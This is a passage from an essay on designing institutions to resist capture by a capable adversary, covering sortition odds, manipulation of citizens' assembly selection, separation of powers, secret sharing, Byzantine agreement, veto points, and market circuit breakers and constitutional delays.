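Once the lots had produced the final 41 electors, they could still outmanoeuvre each other. In 1423, Francesco Foscari became Doge after his votes rose from 17 in the ninth ballot to 26 in the tenth. His supporters had allegedly voted in earlier ballots for someone nobody wanted, which drove others towards Foscari, and then switched to him all at once. Somebody could also have trained the boy who drew the lots. The lots drew only from a small ruling class, and 70 of the 75 Doges elected this way came from families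 that already sat on the Great Council in 1297.

### A board of nine

Suppose a country needs a board of nine people to decide planning appeals by majority vote. If the board is permanent, an adversary knows who the members are and needs to capture five of them. It can study all nine for as long as it likes and start with the five who look weakest.

Now suppose that the country draws a new board from its ten million adults for each appeal, and that the adversary has somehow captured 30% of them. The number of captured members follows the binomial distribution, so the chance of a captured majority is

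$$\sum_{i=5}^{9} \binom{9}{i}\, 0.3^i \; 0.7^{9-i} \approx 9.9\%.$$

Capturing three million people thus gives the adversary less certainty than capturing five members of the permanent board did. With a board of 25, the chance of a captured majority falls to about 1.7%. If the board keeps nine members but needs seven votes to grant an appeal, the chance that the adversary can grant one by itself is about 0.4%.

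If an adversary needs only one favourable ruling and can bring ten separate appeals, it has about a 65% chance of getting at least one captured majority. The seven-vote rule cuts that to about 4%, but it also lets any three members block an appeal, and a 30% faction gets three or more of the nine seats 54% of the time. The rule is therefore good only where wrongly refusing an appeal does much less harm than wrongly granting it.

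### How organisers really draw an assembly

These calculations assume that everyone drawn turns up. Modern citizens' assemblies, which governments have convened on subjects from abortion to food waste, can't rely on that. Organisers first invite a large random sample of the public, and those who accept form the pool from which members are chosen. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* describes such pools as usually "highly self-selected" in both demographics and ideology, and *Criteria for a representative citizens’ assembly* (2019) reports that only about 4% of invitations are accepted.

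Low take-up lets an organised minority become overrepresented in the pool of people who accept. Suppose an adversary has captured 5% of the public, all of whom accept if invited, and that everyone else accepts at the usual rate of 4%. Of 1,000 invitations, 50 go to captured people, who all accept, and 950 go to others, of whom 38 accept. Captured people then make up 57% of the pool. A board of nine drawn from that pool has a captured majority about two times in three, compared with about once in 30,000 if the organisers could draw from the public directly.

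The gap between the people who volunteer for assemblies and the public matters more as assemblies take on contested questions. The assemblies listed in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) include one on drug use in Ireland and one on climate policy in the Netherlands. Compulsory service, as for juries, would close the gap, but few governments would want to fine people for missing a weekend assembly on food waste.

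Organisers instead use quotas to correct for imbalances in the pool. They might require exactly 50 women on a panel of 100, and between 20 and 23 members with a college degree. Volunteers report their own traits, and software picks a random panel that meets every quota. Quotas on sex or education do little against the adversary just described if it has followers in every group. Quotas also give volunteers a reason to lie about their traits.

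### What volunteers gain by lying

*Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with numbers based on a real case. Organisers want ten people for a panel on climate policy. In the population, 80% are more concerned about the climate and 20% are less concerned, so they reserve eight seats for the first group and two for the second. But of the 100 volunteers, 96 are more concerned and only four less.

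Organisers can check a volunteer's age but not how worried she is about the climate. If she is concerned and says so, she competes with 95 others for eight seats and has about an 8% chance of getting one. If she claims to be unconcerned, she competes with four others for two seats, and her chance is 40%. If she gets in that way, her side also gains a seat meant for people who are unconcerned.

No selection algorithm can entirely remove the incentive to lie about which group one belongs to. When some groups volunteer less than others, the algorithm has to give their volunteers better odds to make the panel representative, so other people can improve their odds by claiming to belong to those groups. But how much they can gain by lying varies greatly between algorithms.

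Leximin, which organisers use widely, makes the lowest selection probability in the pool as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. A related method, Nash welfare, maximises the product of everyone's probabilities. Both methods focus on raising low probabilities and do little to limit high ones.

Quotas can leave most volunteers with no chance of selection, as Flanigan and colleagues proved with an example, restated here in terms of opinions. Suppose exactly half the panel must be worried about the climate, and exactly half must trust parliament. Most volunteers are worried and distrustful. A few are worried and trusting, a few are unworried and distrustful, and none are unworried and trusting. Everyone who fills a trusting seat is therefore also worried, which uses up the worried half of the panel. The other half must go to the unworried and distrustful, so the worried and distrustful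 majority cannot be selected.

Now suppose one of them claims to be unworried and trusting. For each member of her old group on the panel, there must now also be someone of the type she claims to be, and she is the only one in the pool. To give hundreds of people a chance above zero, Leximin always seats her, so her lie raises her own chance from 0 to 100%. Nash welfare does the same. Such cases exist for pools of any size, so recruiting more volunteers doesn't rule them out. In the same example, a coalition smaller than half the panel can get all its members seated.

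These are worst cases, and the proof assumes that the liars know the whole pool. Flanigan and colleagues call that assumption somewhat adversarial, but note that people could infer the likely pool from census data and past assemblies. An adversary who predicts turnout better than the organisers do would nearly have that knowledge.

No algorithm can make the most a liar can gain shrink faster than in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the size of the pool. Flanigan and colleagues reach this rate by keeping the highest selection probability as low as possible, but their method often leaves many volunteers with no chance of selection. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) proposes a compromise called Goldilocks, which penalizes both very high and very low probabilities. Under Goldilocks, a coalition of $c$ liars can raise a member's chance by at most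 order $\sqrt{c}/n$ if every type of volunteer is common in the pool.

De Azevedo and Gölz's method, MaxEntropy, makes every panel that meets the quotas equally likely to be chosen. Drawing people at random from the pool until a panel meets the quotas would achieve this but take far too long, so their software counts the valid panels in stages and samples from them. It produced a panel within 20 minutes for 78 of 86 real selection problems, and the eight failures all had quotas on at least eight traits. Under assumptions equivalent to those of Flanigan and colleagues, de Azevedo and Gölz prove that MaxEntropy also achieves the best possible resistance to lying as the pool grows.

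Real volunteer pools can be too small or lopsided for that to help. De Azevedo and Gölz compared MaxEntropy, Leximin, Goldilocks and an older method on 47 real problems. With each method, at least half of the problems had a volunteer whose chance of selection was essentially 100%, presumably because few others could fill some quota. An adversary who can identify that volunteer knows one member of the panel before the draw.

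### Working on members after the draw

An adversary can also wait for the draw and then try to capture the people selected. This works better the longer members serve, and a board chosen by lot for long terms ends up much like a permanent one. Suppose that a board of nine starts with no captured members and that each member who is still honest has a 1% chance of being captured in any week. The chance of a captured majority is about 1 in 100,000 after four weeks, 28% after a year, and above 99% after four years.

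Short terms protect less well against a more capable adversary. If its chance of capturing each honest member is 10% a week rather than 1%, its chance of controlling a majority after four weeks rises from 0.001% to 16%. An adversary might reach the higher rate by modelling each member well enough to know who is in debt, who is lonely and who gives way under pressure.

Sequestration is a more direct defense. It means cutting members off from outsiders until they decide, as courts sometimes do with juries. This blocks bribes and threats if the guards are honest and nobody can reach the members' families. But members of a citizens' assembly still need to hear evidence, which an adversary can shape. The adversary may find one argument that sways every member, whoever is chosen.

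Athens went furthest in limiting the time for bribery by having jurors learn which court they would sit in and give their verdict on the same day. This suits a question that someone new to the case can grasp in an afternoon, such as whether a man broke a contract. But members of a panel who had one day to set safety rules for chemical plants would have to rely heavily on the staff who briefed them. Those staff are permanent and identifiable, so the adversary would study them instead.

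### How much depends on the pool

Before the draw, sortition offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on how clever the adversary is. If the lot is honest and the adversary has captured 30% of the pool, a board of nine will have a captured majority 9.9% of the time.

But the 30% figure is an assumption, and a more intelligent adversary can probably increase its share of the pool by persuading more of the public or getting its followers to volunteer. The chance of a captured majority on a board of nine rises to 27% if the adversary holds 40% of the pool, and to 73% if it holds 60%. For a board of 25, the chances are 15% and 85%. Enlarging the board helps only while the adversary holds less than half the pool.

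After the draw, the guarantee depends on the adversary having too little time or access to reach the members, and a more intelligent adversary can do more with the same amount of each. Sortition is therefore strongest when service is compulsory, the question is simple and the members decide within a day. A volunteer assembly that meets over several months is much less protected, because the adversary can influence who joins the pool and study the members once it knows their names.

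## Separation of powers and duplicated checks

A board chosen by lot loses most of its protection once the adversary knows who sits on it and has time to influence them. Dividing power among several bodies is meant for this situation. The designer accepts that the adversary will capture some officials, and tries to ensure that it must capture several, in different bodies, to get its way.

Power can be divided by separation or by redundancy. Under *separation*, different bodies carry out different steps. One inspector measures a chemical plant's emissions, another office sets the fine, and a court hears the appeal. Under *redundancy*, several bodies check the same step, as when two laboratories test the same sample. Separation stops one captured official from running the whole process, but it doesn't catch an error within a step. If the plant's manager has captured the inspector, the office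 and the court will rely on a false number even if both are honest. A second laboratory would expose the false number, but it wouldn't stop one office from both setting the fine and hearing the appeal.

### Ambition against ambition

James Madison made the classic argument for separation of powers in *The Federalist 51* (1788), during the debate over ratifying the American constitution. In his view, written boundaries between departments of government do not hold by themselves. Each department needs legal powers to resist the others, and its members need selfish reasons to use them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A senator whose own importance depends on the Senate will defend it against a president, even if she cares little about the constitution.

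Madison also wanted to stop capture from spreading from one department to another. He argued that members of one department should have as little say as possible in appointing members of another, and should not depend on the other department for their pay. He made an exception for judges, who need special qualifications and whose permanent tenure soon frees them from whoever appointed them. Because the legislature is the strongest branch in a republic, he would split it into chambers elected in different ways and connected as little as possible. The federal system divides power again, between the states and the national government.

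Madison applied similar reasoning to the public. In *The Federalist 10*, published the previous November, and again at the end of *The Federalist 51*, he argued that a large republic contains so many interests and sects that a majority will seldom unite behind an unjust aim. Part of his argument in the earlier essay was that people who share such an aim have trouble discovering how many they are and acting together in a large country. A superior modeller could solve this problem for them by predicting which of several hundred small groups would join a coalition and what each would want in return. The country's size therefore protects it less against such an adversary than against the factions Madison had in mind.

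### Reliable government from unreliable parts

The political scientist Martin Landau defended redundancy in a 1969 article, against administrators who wanted to remove every overlap between agencies. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes his central claim, taken from von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable components, that each added part cuts the chance of failure by a constant factor. If one agency misses a dangerous shipment 10% of the time, a second independent agency cuts the misses to 1% and a third to 0.1%, at three times the cost of one agency. By contrast, a process with 100 steps and no backups succeeds only 36.6% of the time, even if each step works 99% of the time.

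Duplication also helps an organisation notice its errors. As Acquisition Talk points out, the American defence department was paying over $400 million per rocket launch on average, and didn't learn that a launch could cost under $100 million until SpaceX had built a rival rocket. Similarly, if two inspectorates disagree about a plant, there is reason to investigate even if nobody knows which is wrong.

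Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The arrogance of optimism*, extended the argument into a general attack on efficiency as a goal for public bodies. An organisation with the fewest possible people and units has no protection when one of them fails. They cited the Boeing 747's three inertial navigation systems as an example of such protection. They also wanted independent experts to search every plan in advance for its most dangerous failures.

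Critics regard most duplication in government as waste. Doran, in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011), cites Milton Friedman, who wanted to replace overlapping welfare programmes with cash payments, and an official count of 82 federal programmes for teacher quality. Doran attributes the overlap mainly to congressional committees protecting their jurisdictions. Few of these programmes, then, were created to make government more reliable, and duplication does that only if the duplicates fail independently.

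Landau's argument has another limit when the threat is an adversary. A worn relay fails at random, but a captured official can work well for years and then fail deliberately at a critical moment. Cryptographers and computer scientists have designed systems to handle deliberate component failures.

### Sharing a signature

Businesses and banks use *separation of duties*, the rule that nobody can complete a sensitive transaction alone. For instance, one clerk may order goods while another approves the payment. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) discusses a company that requires three executives to sign every cheque, so that a dishonest executive needs two accomplices.

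His paper shows how to enforce such a rule on a secret, such as the key a company uses to sign its cheques electronically. The scheme splits the secret into $n$ shares so that any $k$ of them recover it, but any $k-1$ reveal nothing about it. Physical locks are a poor way to enforce such a rule. A cabinet that any six of eleven scientists can open, but no five can, needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

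The case $k=2$ uses the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point does not. Suppose the secret is 7. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line $q(x) = 7 + 3x$. She does the arithmetic modulo 11, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The first holder receives $q(1) = 10$, the second $q(2) = 2$ and the third $q(3) = 5$. Any two holders can reconstruct the line and compute the secret, $q(0) = 7$.

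The first holder alone knows only that the secret and the slope add up to 10 modulo 11. For each possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one slope fits, and the dealer was equally likely to draw any of them. So, as with the one-time pad, the share tells its holder nothing about the secret. For larger thresholds, the dealer uses a random curve,

$$q(x) = D + a_1 x + \dots + a_{k-1}x^{k-1} \pmod p,$$

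where $D$ is the secret and $p$ is a prime number larger than both $D$ and $n$. An adversary with $k-1$ shares can fit exactly one such curve to every possible secret, and no amount of computing power will tell it which is right.

With five shares and a threshold of three, the owners can lose two shares and still recover the secret, even if an adversary has copied two of the others. A state could protect the key to its electronic ballots this way. But the method protects only secrets, so it can't split up a committee's judgement about whether a chemical plant is safe.

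### Members who lie to one another

A captured member can also tell different colleagues different things. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) analyzes how many members a group needs for the honest ones to act together despite this. Its example is generals besieging a city, but the problem applies equally to regulators who work in separate offices and talk by telephone.

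Suppose a chair must tell two members either to suspend a plant's licence or to leave it alone, and one of the three people may be a traitor. All honest members must do the same thing, and if the chair is honest, they must follow her order. No procedure can guarantee both:

1. Suppose the chair is honest and tells both members to suspend. Bob is a traitor and tells Alice, "She told me to leave it." Alice must suspend, because the chair is honest.
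2. Now suppose the chair is the traitor. She tells Alice to suspend and Bob to leave the licence alone, and Bob truthfully reports this to Alice. Alice has heard exactly what she heard before, so she must again suspend.
3. Bob has the mirror image of her problem. The chair told him to leave the licence alone, and for all he knows Alice is the one lying. He must leave it alone.
4. Alice and Bob are both honest, and they do opposite things.

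Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust informal arguments like this one, because equally plausible "proofs" in this area have turned out to be wrong. A rigorous proof does confirm the result, which also extends to larger groups. Suppose a procedure let $3f$ members tolerate $f$ traitors. Three people could then run it by each acting out the parts of $f$ members. If one of the three were a traitor, that person would control only $f$ of the parts, so the procedure would still work and three people could tolerate one traitor. The earlier result rules this out, so a group needs at least $3f+1$ members to tolerate $f$ traitors.

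Four people can agree on a decision even if one of them is a traitor. The chair gives her order to three members, each member tells the other two what he heard, and each then follows the majority of the three reports he has. If the chair is honest and one member lies, each honest member still has two true reports, so he follows her order. If the chair is the traitor, all three members are honest and have the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. When the reports give no majority, they use a default agreed in advance.

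A group needs seven people to tolerate two traitors, and its members must also pass on reports of reports. A single order then requires 156 messages, compared with nine in a group of four. The proof also assumes that every message arrives, that the recipient knows who sent it, and that people notice when a message is missing. An adversary who can imitate a colleague's voice on the telephone violates the second assumption.

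Written messages with unforgeable signatures remove the $3f+1$ requirement, because members who compare their orders will catch a chair who signs two contradictory ones. Public institutions can get much the same benefit by publishing orders and recording votes. Digital signatures, however, are usually like ordinary ciphers in that a cleverer adversary might break them.

### Three vetoes

Suppose a new safety rule must pass three independent checks, and an adversary can capture each one with probability 10%. Each check is a *veto point*, a person or body whose refusal is enough to stop a decision. To force a bad rule through, the adversary must capture all three, and its chance of doing so is

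$$0.1^3 = 0.001 = 0.1\%.$$

To block a good rule, it needs only one:

$$1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271 = 27.1\%.$$

A fourth check would cut the chance that a bad rule is forced through to 0.01% and raise the chance that a good rule is blocked to 34.4%. Over 10,000 attempts to force a bad rule and 10,000 to pass a good one, it would prevent nine bad rules and block 729 more good ones, so it is worth adding only if a forced bad rule does more than 81 times as much harm as a blocked good one. The threshold for the third check was nine times.

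These probabilities depend on the checks being independent. If they shared a weakness that gave an adversary control of either all three or none (engineers call this a common-cause failure), both probabilities would be 10%.

Landau's duplicated agencies reverse the two figures when each can act alone. If any one of three offices can issue a permit, an adversary must capture all three to deny a deserving applicant, which happens 0.1% of the time. But it needs to capture only one to get itself an undeserved permit, which happens 27.1% of the time.

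Many adversaries benefit when the government fails to act. A firm with a new product that no statute covers, for example, gains from each year the legislature fails to pass one. Each added veto point gives the firm another target, and it has to win over only the weakest. If it predicts well, it can find the body that was already inclined to refuse and spend nothing on the others. It can also exploit the ambition that Madison relied on by persuading one chamber that the other is trying to take over its powers.

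Some of the founders' generation wanted as many checks as possible. In *Precautionary Constitutionalism*, Vermeule quotes Melancton Smith of New York, who expected Congress to become corrupt eventually and thought it wise to "multiply checks to a greater degree than the present state of things requires". Vermeule compares this to precautionary rules for new drugs or nuclear plants, and notes the critics' reply that keeping things as they are also carries risks. Madison doubted that the president should have an absolute veto. He feared that a president would lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it "perfidiously" on extraordinary ones.

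### Veto players

Vetoes can block a decision even when nobody is corrupt. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) compares countries by their capacity to change policy. It defines a *veto player* as any person or group who must agree to a change. By this measure, a president facing a hostile congress can resemble a coalition of quarrelling parties, although their constitutions look different. According to Princeton University Press's summary of Tsebelis's book *Veto Players*, policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows or their views move further apart.

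For example, suppose safety rules run from 0 (lax) to 10 (strict), the current rule is 5, and each party prefers whatever is closest to its ideal. Party A's ideal is 7, so it will accept anything between 5 and 9. Party B's ideal is 9, so it will accept anything above 5. They can agree on any rule between 5 and 9. Adding a third party whose ideal is 8 changes nothing, because it too would accept that whole range. But if the third party's ideal were 4, it would accept only rules between 3 and 5, so no change could satisfy all three.

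An adversary who profits from the current rule would therefore like to give a veto to someone who wants laxer rules. If it can't, it may be able to persuade party A to want 5.5 instead of 7. A will then reject any rule stricter than 6, so B can't get one. Party A remains honest and still votes for a stricter rule than the current one, so investigators would find no corruption.

Adding veto players does help against an adversary that controls what gets proposed. In the original example, if B can make A a take-it-or-leave-it offer and knows A's limit exactly, B can get a rule just short of 9. An adversary with a better model of A would be good at finding such limits. Wikisum's *Veto Players*, a set of notes on Tsebelis's book, reports that the power to propose matters less as policy becomes harder to change, because the proposer has a smaller range to choose from.

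Veto players also make promises more durable. *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* describes the predominant view that countries with more veto players are better at committing to a policy but worse at adapting it. A random inspection programme would benefit from this durability, since it fails if the agency can quietly stop visiting. But a legislature that can't change its rules also can't close a loophole that an adversary has found. Lynn (2011), in *Federalist No. 51*, asks whether gridlock in the United States has already gone too far.

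### Breaking a deadlock

Shamir saw that requiring everyone's consent would let any one member paralyse a group. He suggested requiring $k$ of $n$ members instead, and choosing $k$ and $n$ to set how many people can act and how many can block. An adversary must then capture $k$ members to force an action and $n-k+1$ to block it. With the same 10% chance of capturing each member, the probabilities of forcing and blocking an action are as follows.

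| Approvals needed | Adversary can force a bad action | Adversary can block a good action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Requiring two approvals out of three instead of all three makes it about ten times harder for an adversary to block a decision, but 28 times easier to force one through. Adding members can reduce both risks. To prevent $f$ captured members from either blocking or forcing a decision, a group needs at least $2f+1$ members, or $3f+1$ if they must also reach agreement through unsigned messages. However, a group of five requires five competent, separately staffed bodies to examine the same file.

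An override rule keeps the veto but lets a larger majority defeat it. In the United States, two-thirds of each chamber of Congress can override the president's veto. An adversary using the veto to block a law must therefore control both the president and more than a third of one chamber. But an adversary that controls two-thirds of each chamber can pass laws without the president's consent.

Designers can also choose what happens if the bodies fail to agree. The generals in Lamport and colleagues' paper, for example, retreat if they receive no order. Suppose the chemical plant's licence expires every five years and three bodies must approve its renewal. A deadlock then closes the plant, so its owner has no reason to cause one. If the licence is permanent and three bodies must agree to revoke it, the owner needs to win over only one of them. However, a rival firm could capture one of the three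 bodies to close a safe plant, and refusing to approve a new vaccine during an epidemic may be more dangerous than approving it.

Stopping an action can also require fewer people than starting it. Bruce Ackerman's "supermajoritarian escalator", which Vermeule describes, would let a president keep emergency powers only if successively larger supermajorities of Congress approved them, so a smaller and smaller minority could end the emergency as time passed. This would make it harder for a president to prolong an invented crisis, but it would also make it harder to keep powers that are needed in a long, real one. South Korea's constitution lets a simple majority of the National Assembly end martial law, and the Assembly used this power in December 2024.

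### How many officials the adversary can capture

The number of members an adversary must control to defeat a threshold does not depend on how intelligent it is. If an action needs three of five approvals and the adversary controls two members, those two can't approve it by themselves. If a secret is split so that three shares are needed to reconstruct it, two shares reveal nothing about it, however much computing power the adversary has. In a group of four with one traitor, the three loyal members can still reach agreement whatever the traitor says, provided that messages get through and the members know who sent them.

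But all of these guarantees assume that the adversary has captured fewer members than the threshold, and a more intelligent adversary can capture more. As with boards chosen by lot, adding members to a majority vote helps only while the chance of capturing each one is below half. If that chance is 60%, the adversary controls a majority of a five-member body 68.3% of the time, which makes the body easier to control than a single official. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) warned of the same effect in computers in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, where they noted that tripling a component and taking a majority vote can do harm if the original was unreliable.

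Newer designs depend on the same assumption. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a separation of powers for economies of AI agents, in which the agents write rules, fixed software carries them out, and human owners answer for what their agents do. It assumes that most owners are reasonable.

Shamir suggested a partial protection for secrets, in which the dealer regularly issues new shares of the same secret so that shares an adversary stole last year can't be combined with those it steals this year. Officials are harder to replace than shares, so an adversary can capture one this year and another the next until it reaches the threshold. The threshold arithmetic doesn't protect against this, because it takes the number of captured members as given.

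## Circuit breakers and mandatory delays

An adversary that captures officials one at a time can reach any threshold if nobody notices, and institutions are slow to notice. A committee may meet once a week and a court may take a year to hear a case, while an adversary with AI systems can act thousands of times overnight. Circuit breakers and mandatory delays both give institutions time to catch up. A circuit breaker acts only when something triggers it, whereas a mandatory delay applies to everyone whether or not anything looks wrong.

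Suppose an agency can decide 40 licence applications a day, and the law treats an application as approved if the agency hasn't decided it within 30 working days. Legislators write such rules to stop officials from delaying decisions. An adversary sends 10,000 machine-written applications in one night. The staff decide 1,200 before the deadline, and the other 8,800 are approved unread. The adversary only needed to know how fast the staff read, so it didn't have to bribe anyone or predict any decision. The attack would fail if the 30-day clock stopped whenever more than 1,200 applications were waiting.

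### The parts of a circuit breaker

The agency's trigger is a backlog of 1,200, and a computer could stop the clock as soon as the count passes that number. Nobody could bribe or persuade the computer, but it would miss any attack that didn't push the backlog above 1,200. The agency could instead let its director stop the clock whenever she suspects an attack. She might catch an attack that the rule's drafters never imagined, but an adversary would also have a new reason to try to control her.

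The drafters must also decide what happens to existing licences during a pause, because anyone who benefits from the pause has a reason to cause it, as with a deadlock between vetoes. If old licences stay valid, for instance, the owner of a dangerous plant who expects a refusal can flood the agency with applications to trigger a pause and keep operating.

Finally, the institution needs a way to restart the clock after a halt. The clock can restart automatically after a fixed time, which prevents the director from prolonging a halt that suits her, but the attack may still be under way at that point. If the director must first certify that the danger is over, she can prolong the halt for as long as she wants.

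### False alarms and missed alarms

A more sensitive trigger catches more attacks but halts more ordinary business. Suppose attacks happen on one day in 1,000, and a trigger fires on 99% of attack days and 2% of ordinary days. Over 10,000 days, it catches almost all of the ten attacks but also fires on about 200 ordinary days, so roughly 20 of every 21 halts are false alarms.

Let $p$ be the probability that an attack is under way when the trigger fires, $h$ the harm that a halt would prevent, and $c$ the cost of halting for nothing. Halting is worthwhile when

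$$p\,h > (1-p)\,c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{c+h}.$$

Here $p$ is about 0.047, so the trigger is worth having only if stopping one attack prevents more harm than about 20 needless halts cause. An adversary can exploit this tradeoff. If it causes enough false alarms, officials may loosen the trigger, and it can then attack.

### Halting the stock market

American stock exchanges have adjusted the same kind of trigger for over thirty years. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6%. The exchanges responded in 1988 with a rule that stopped all share trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day, and for two hours if it fell 400. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which representatives of the exchanges wrote with advisers from large trading firms, traces the rule's later history.

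In 1988, the first trigger was a fall of 250 points, about 12% of the Dow. As share prices rose, a fixed number of points became a smaller percentage fall. The exchanges raised the trigger to 350 points in early 1997, but when the Dow first fell that far in a day, on 27 October that year, the drop was only 4.54%. The Dow had fallen by that percentage on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading stopped for half an hour. After it resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, which closed the market for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, later found little evidence of strain that would have justified the halt.

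The exchanges then raised the triggers to falls of 10%, 20% and 30%. On 6 May 2010, the Dow dropped about 9% and rebounded within minutes, its most violent swing in years, but the fall was too small to trigger a halt. The present triggers date from 2012 and use the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. A fall of 7% or 13% from the previous day's close halts trading for 15 minutes if it happens before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

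After 2010, the exchanges also added a separate breaker for each security. According to *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016), a computer kept a band around the security's recent average price. The band extended 5% either way for the most traded securities, and double that in the first 15 minutes of the day. If the best available price stayed at the edge of the band for more than 15 seconds, trading in that security stopped for at least five minutes.

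On 24 August 2015, these breakers tripped 1,278 times, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. The fund industry's trade body, the ICI, counts more than 1,300. Most of the halts involved exchange-traded funds (ETFs) and similar products, which hold a basket of shares but trade like a single share. Gerig and Murphy count 302 of 1,569 ETFs that halted, which means many of them must have halted several times. Funds that moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times more likely to halt than those that moved least closely with it.

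One set of safeguards helped trigger another that morning. Precautions against a sell-off had kept nearly half of the shares that the ETFs held from starting to trade on the New York Stock Exchange. Traders can't easily value a fund when they can't see the prices of the shares it holds, and InvestmentNews links the funds' rapid falls to this difficulty. Halting only part of a connected system can leave the rest running without information it needs.

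The market-wide breaker did not trip. According to an SEC staff note reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the official S&P 500 used Friday's closing price for any share that had not yet opened on its home exchange. The index therefore fell 5.2%, while the largest fund that tracks it fell 7.8%. That fund was back above its opening price by 9:40, so the halt that the stale prices prevented might have been unnecessary.

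The breaker tripped four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread.

| Date | Halt began | S&P 500's lowest point that day | At the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without harming it, but its members were reviewing their own rules and could not observe how those four days would have gone without halts. Their report also records a weakness that a fast adversary could exploit. Computers promptly halted trading in more than 9,000 securities, while CME, the exchange where S&P 500 futures trade, halted trading by hand after its staff heard the news on a conference call. That took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the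 gaps.

### The magnet effect

A trader who expects a halt may rush to sell before it begins, pushing the price towards the trigger. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) shows that it can arise without panic or inside information.

Their model has two investors who disagree about what a share will eventually pay. The optimist borrows from the pessimist to buy more shares. While the market is open, the share price is an average of what each thinks the share is worth, weighted by how much wealth each has. The market closes until the end of the period if the price $S_t$ falls by a fraction $\alpha$ from its opening level, that is, when

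$$S_t \le (1-\alpha)\,S_0 .$$

Once the breaker closes the market, nobody can sell. More bad news could ruin an optimist who was still in debt, and the model's investors value wealth $W$ at $\ln W$, which makes ruin infinitely bad. The optimist must therefore sell shares to pay off his debt before the market closes. The price has to fall until the pessimist is willing to hold them, however little of the total wealth the pessimist owns. Both investors expect this, so the optimist starts selling early. Prices are lower and swing more as the threshold gets closer, and the market is more likely to hit the threshold than it would be without a breaker.

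For example, suppose the optimist values a share at 100 and the pessimist values it at 90. If the optimist has 90% of the wealth, the price is 99 without a breaker and 90 when a breaker closes the market. If they have equal wealth, the price falls only from 95 to 90. This difference explains Chen and colleagues' finding that a breaker increases volatility more when pessimists have less of the money. They also warn designers against setting a trigger from records that predate the breaker, because those records understate how often it will trip.

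China seemed to provide an example in January 2016, when its regulator introduced a market-wide breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the market hit the first trigger, reopened, and hit the second seven minutes later. It hit both again on 7 January, when the whole session lasted 30 minutes, and the regulator suspended the rule that day. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of Chinese stocks and found that one measure of the pull towards their individual price limits grew six-fold when the index was within 3% of the market-wide trigger.

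American evidence is mixed. The published version of the model, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), adds data that support its predictions, and the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that prices in March 2020 seemed to fall faster near the threshold. But the World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body with an interest in defending halts, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before them. The MWCB Working Group points out that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March 2020 and went no further, but that is one day against four on which it did reach 7%, too few to settle the matter. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that the March halts made prices more volatile just after reopening but brought back buyers for the worst-hit shares.

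A difference in design may explain much of the disagreement. In the model, a halt lasts for the rest of the period. In China, and in the American market in 1997, a second trigger close to the first closed the market for the rest of the day. In March 2020, a trader who failed to sell before the halt had to wait only 15 minutes, and the trigger that would close the market for the day was a further 13 percentage points away. People have more reason to rush when they expect a long halt. If a government announced a long freeze on new building permits once a region had issued 500 of them, developers would apply early and the region would reach 500 sooner.

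### Delays written into constitutions

Constitutional delays usually have no trigger, so nobody can rush to act before one is reached. Sweden's parliament can change the constitution only by passing the same text twice, with a general election in between. An adversary that captures a majority for one night can't amend the constitution with it, and voters have a chance to remove that majority before the second vote. Some blockchain systems impose a similar wait, called a time lock, before a change to their code takes effect.

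A *suspensive veto* can delay a decision but not block it permanently. Since 1949, Britain's House of Lords has been able to hold up most bills from the House of Commons for about a year, after which the Commons can pass them alone. Such a veto limits what an adversary can gain by capturing a body whose only aim is to block. But an adversary can time the delay to fall just before an election, after which a new Commons may not want the bill.

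Cooling-off periods are mandatory delays in disputes. Under a 1947 American law, the president can ask a court to suspend a strike or lockout for up to 80 days if it threatens national health or safety. Both sides know when the 80 days will end, so they can use the time to negotiate or to prepare for a renewed strike or lockout.

All these delays also slow repairs. If an adversary finds a loophole in the Swedish constitution just after an election, parliament may need most of four years to close it, unless it calls an early election.

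### The Romanian annulment

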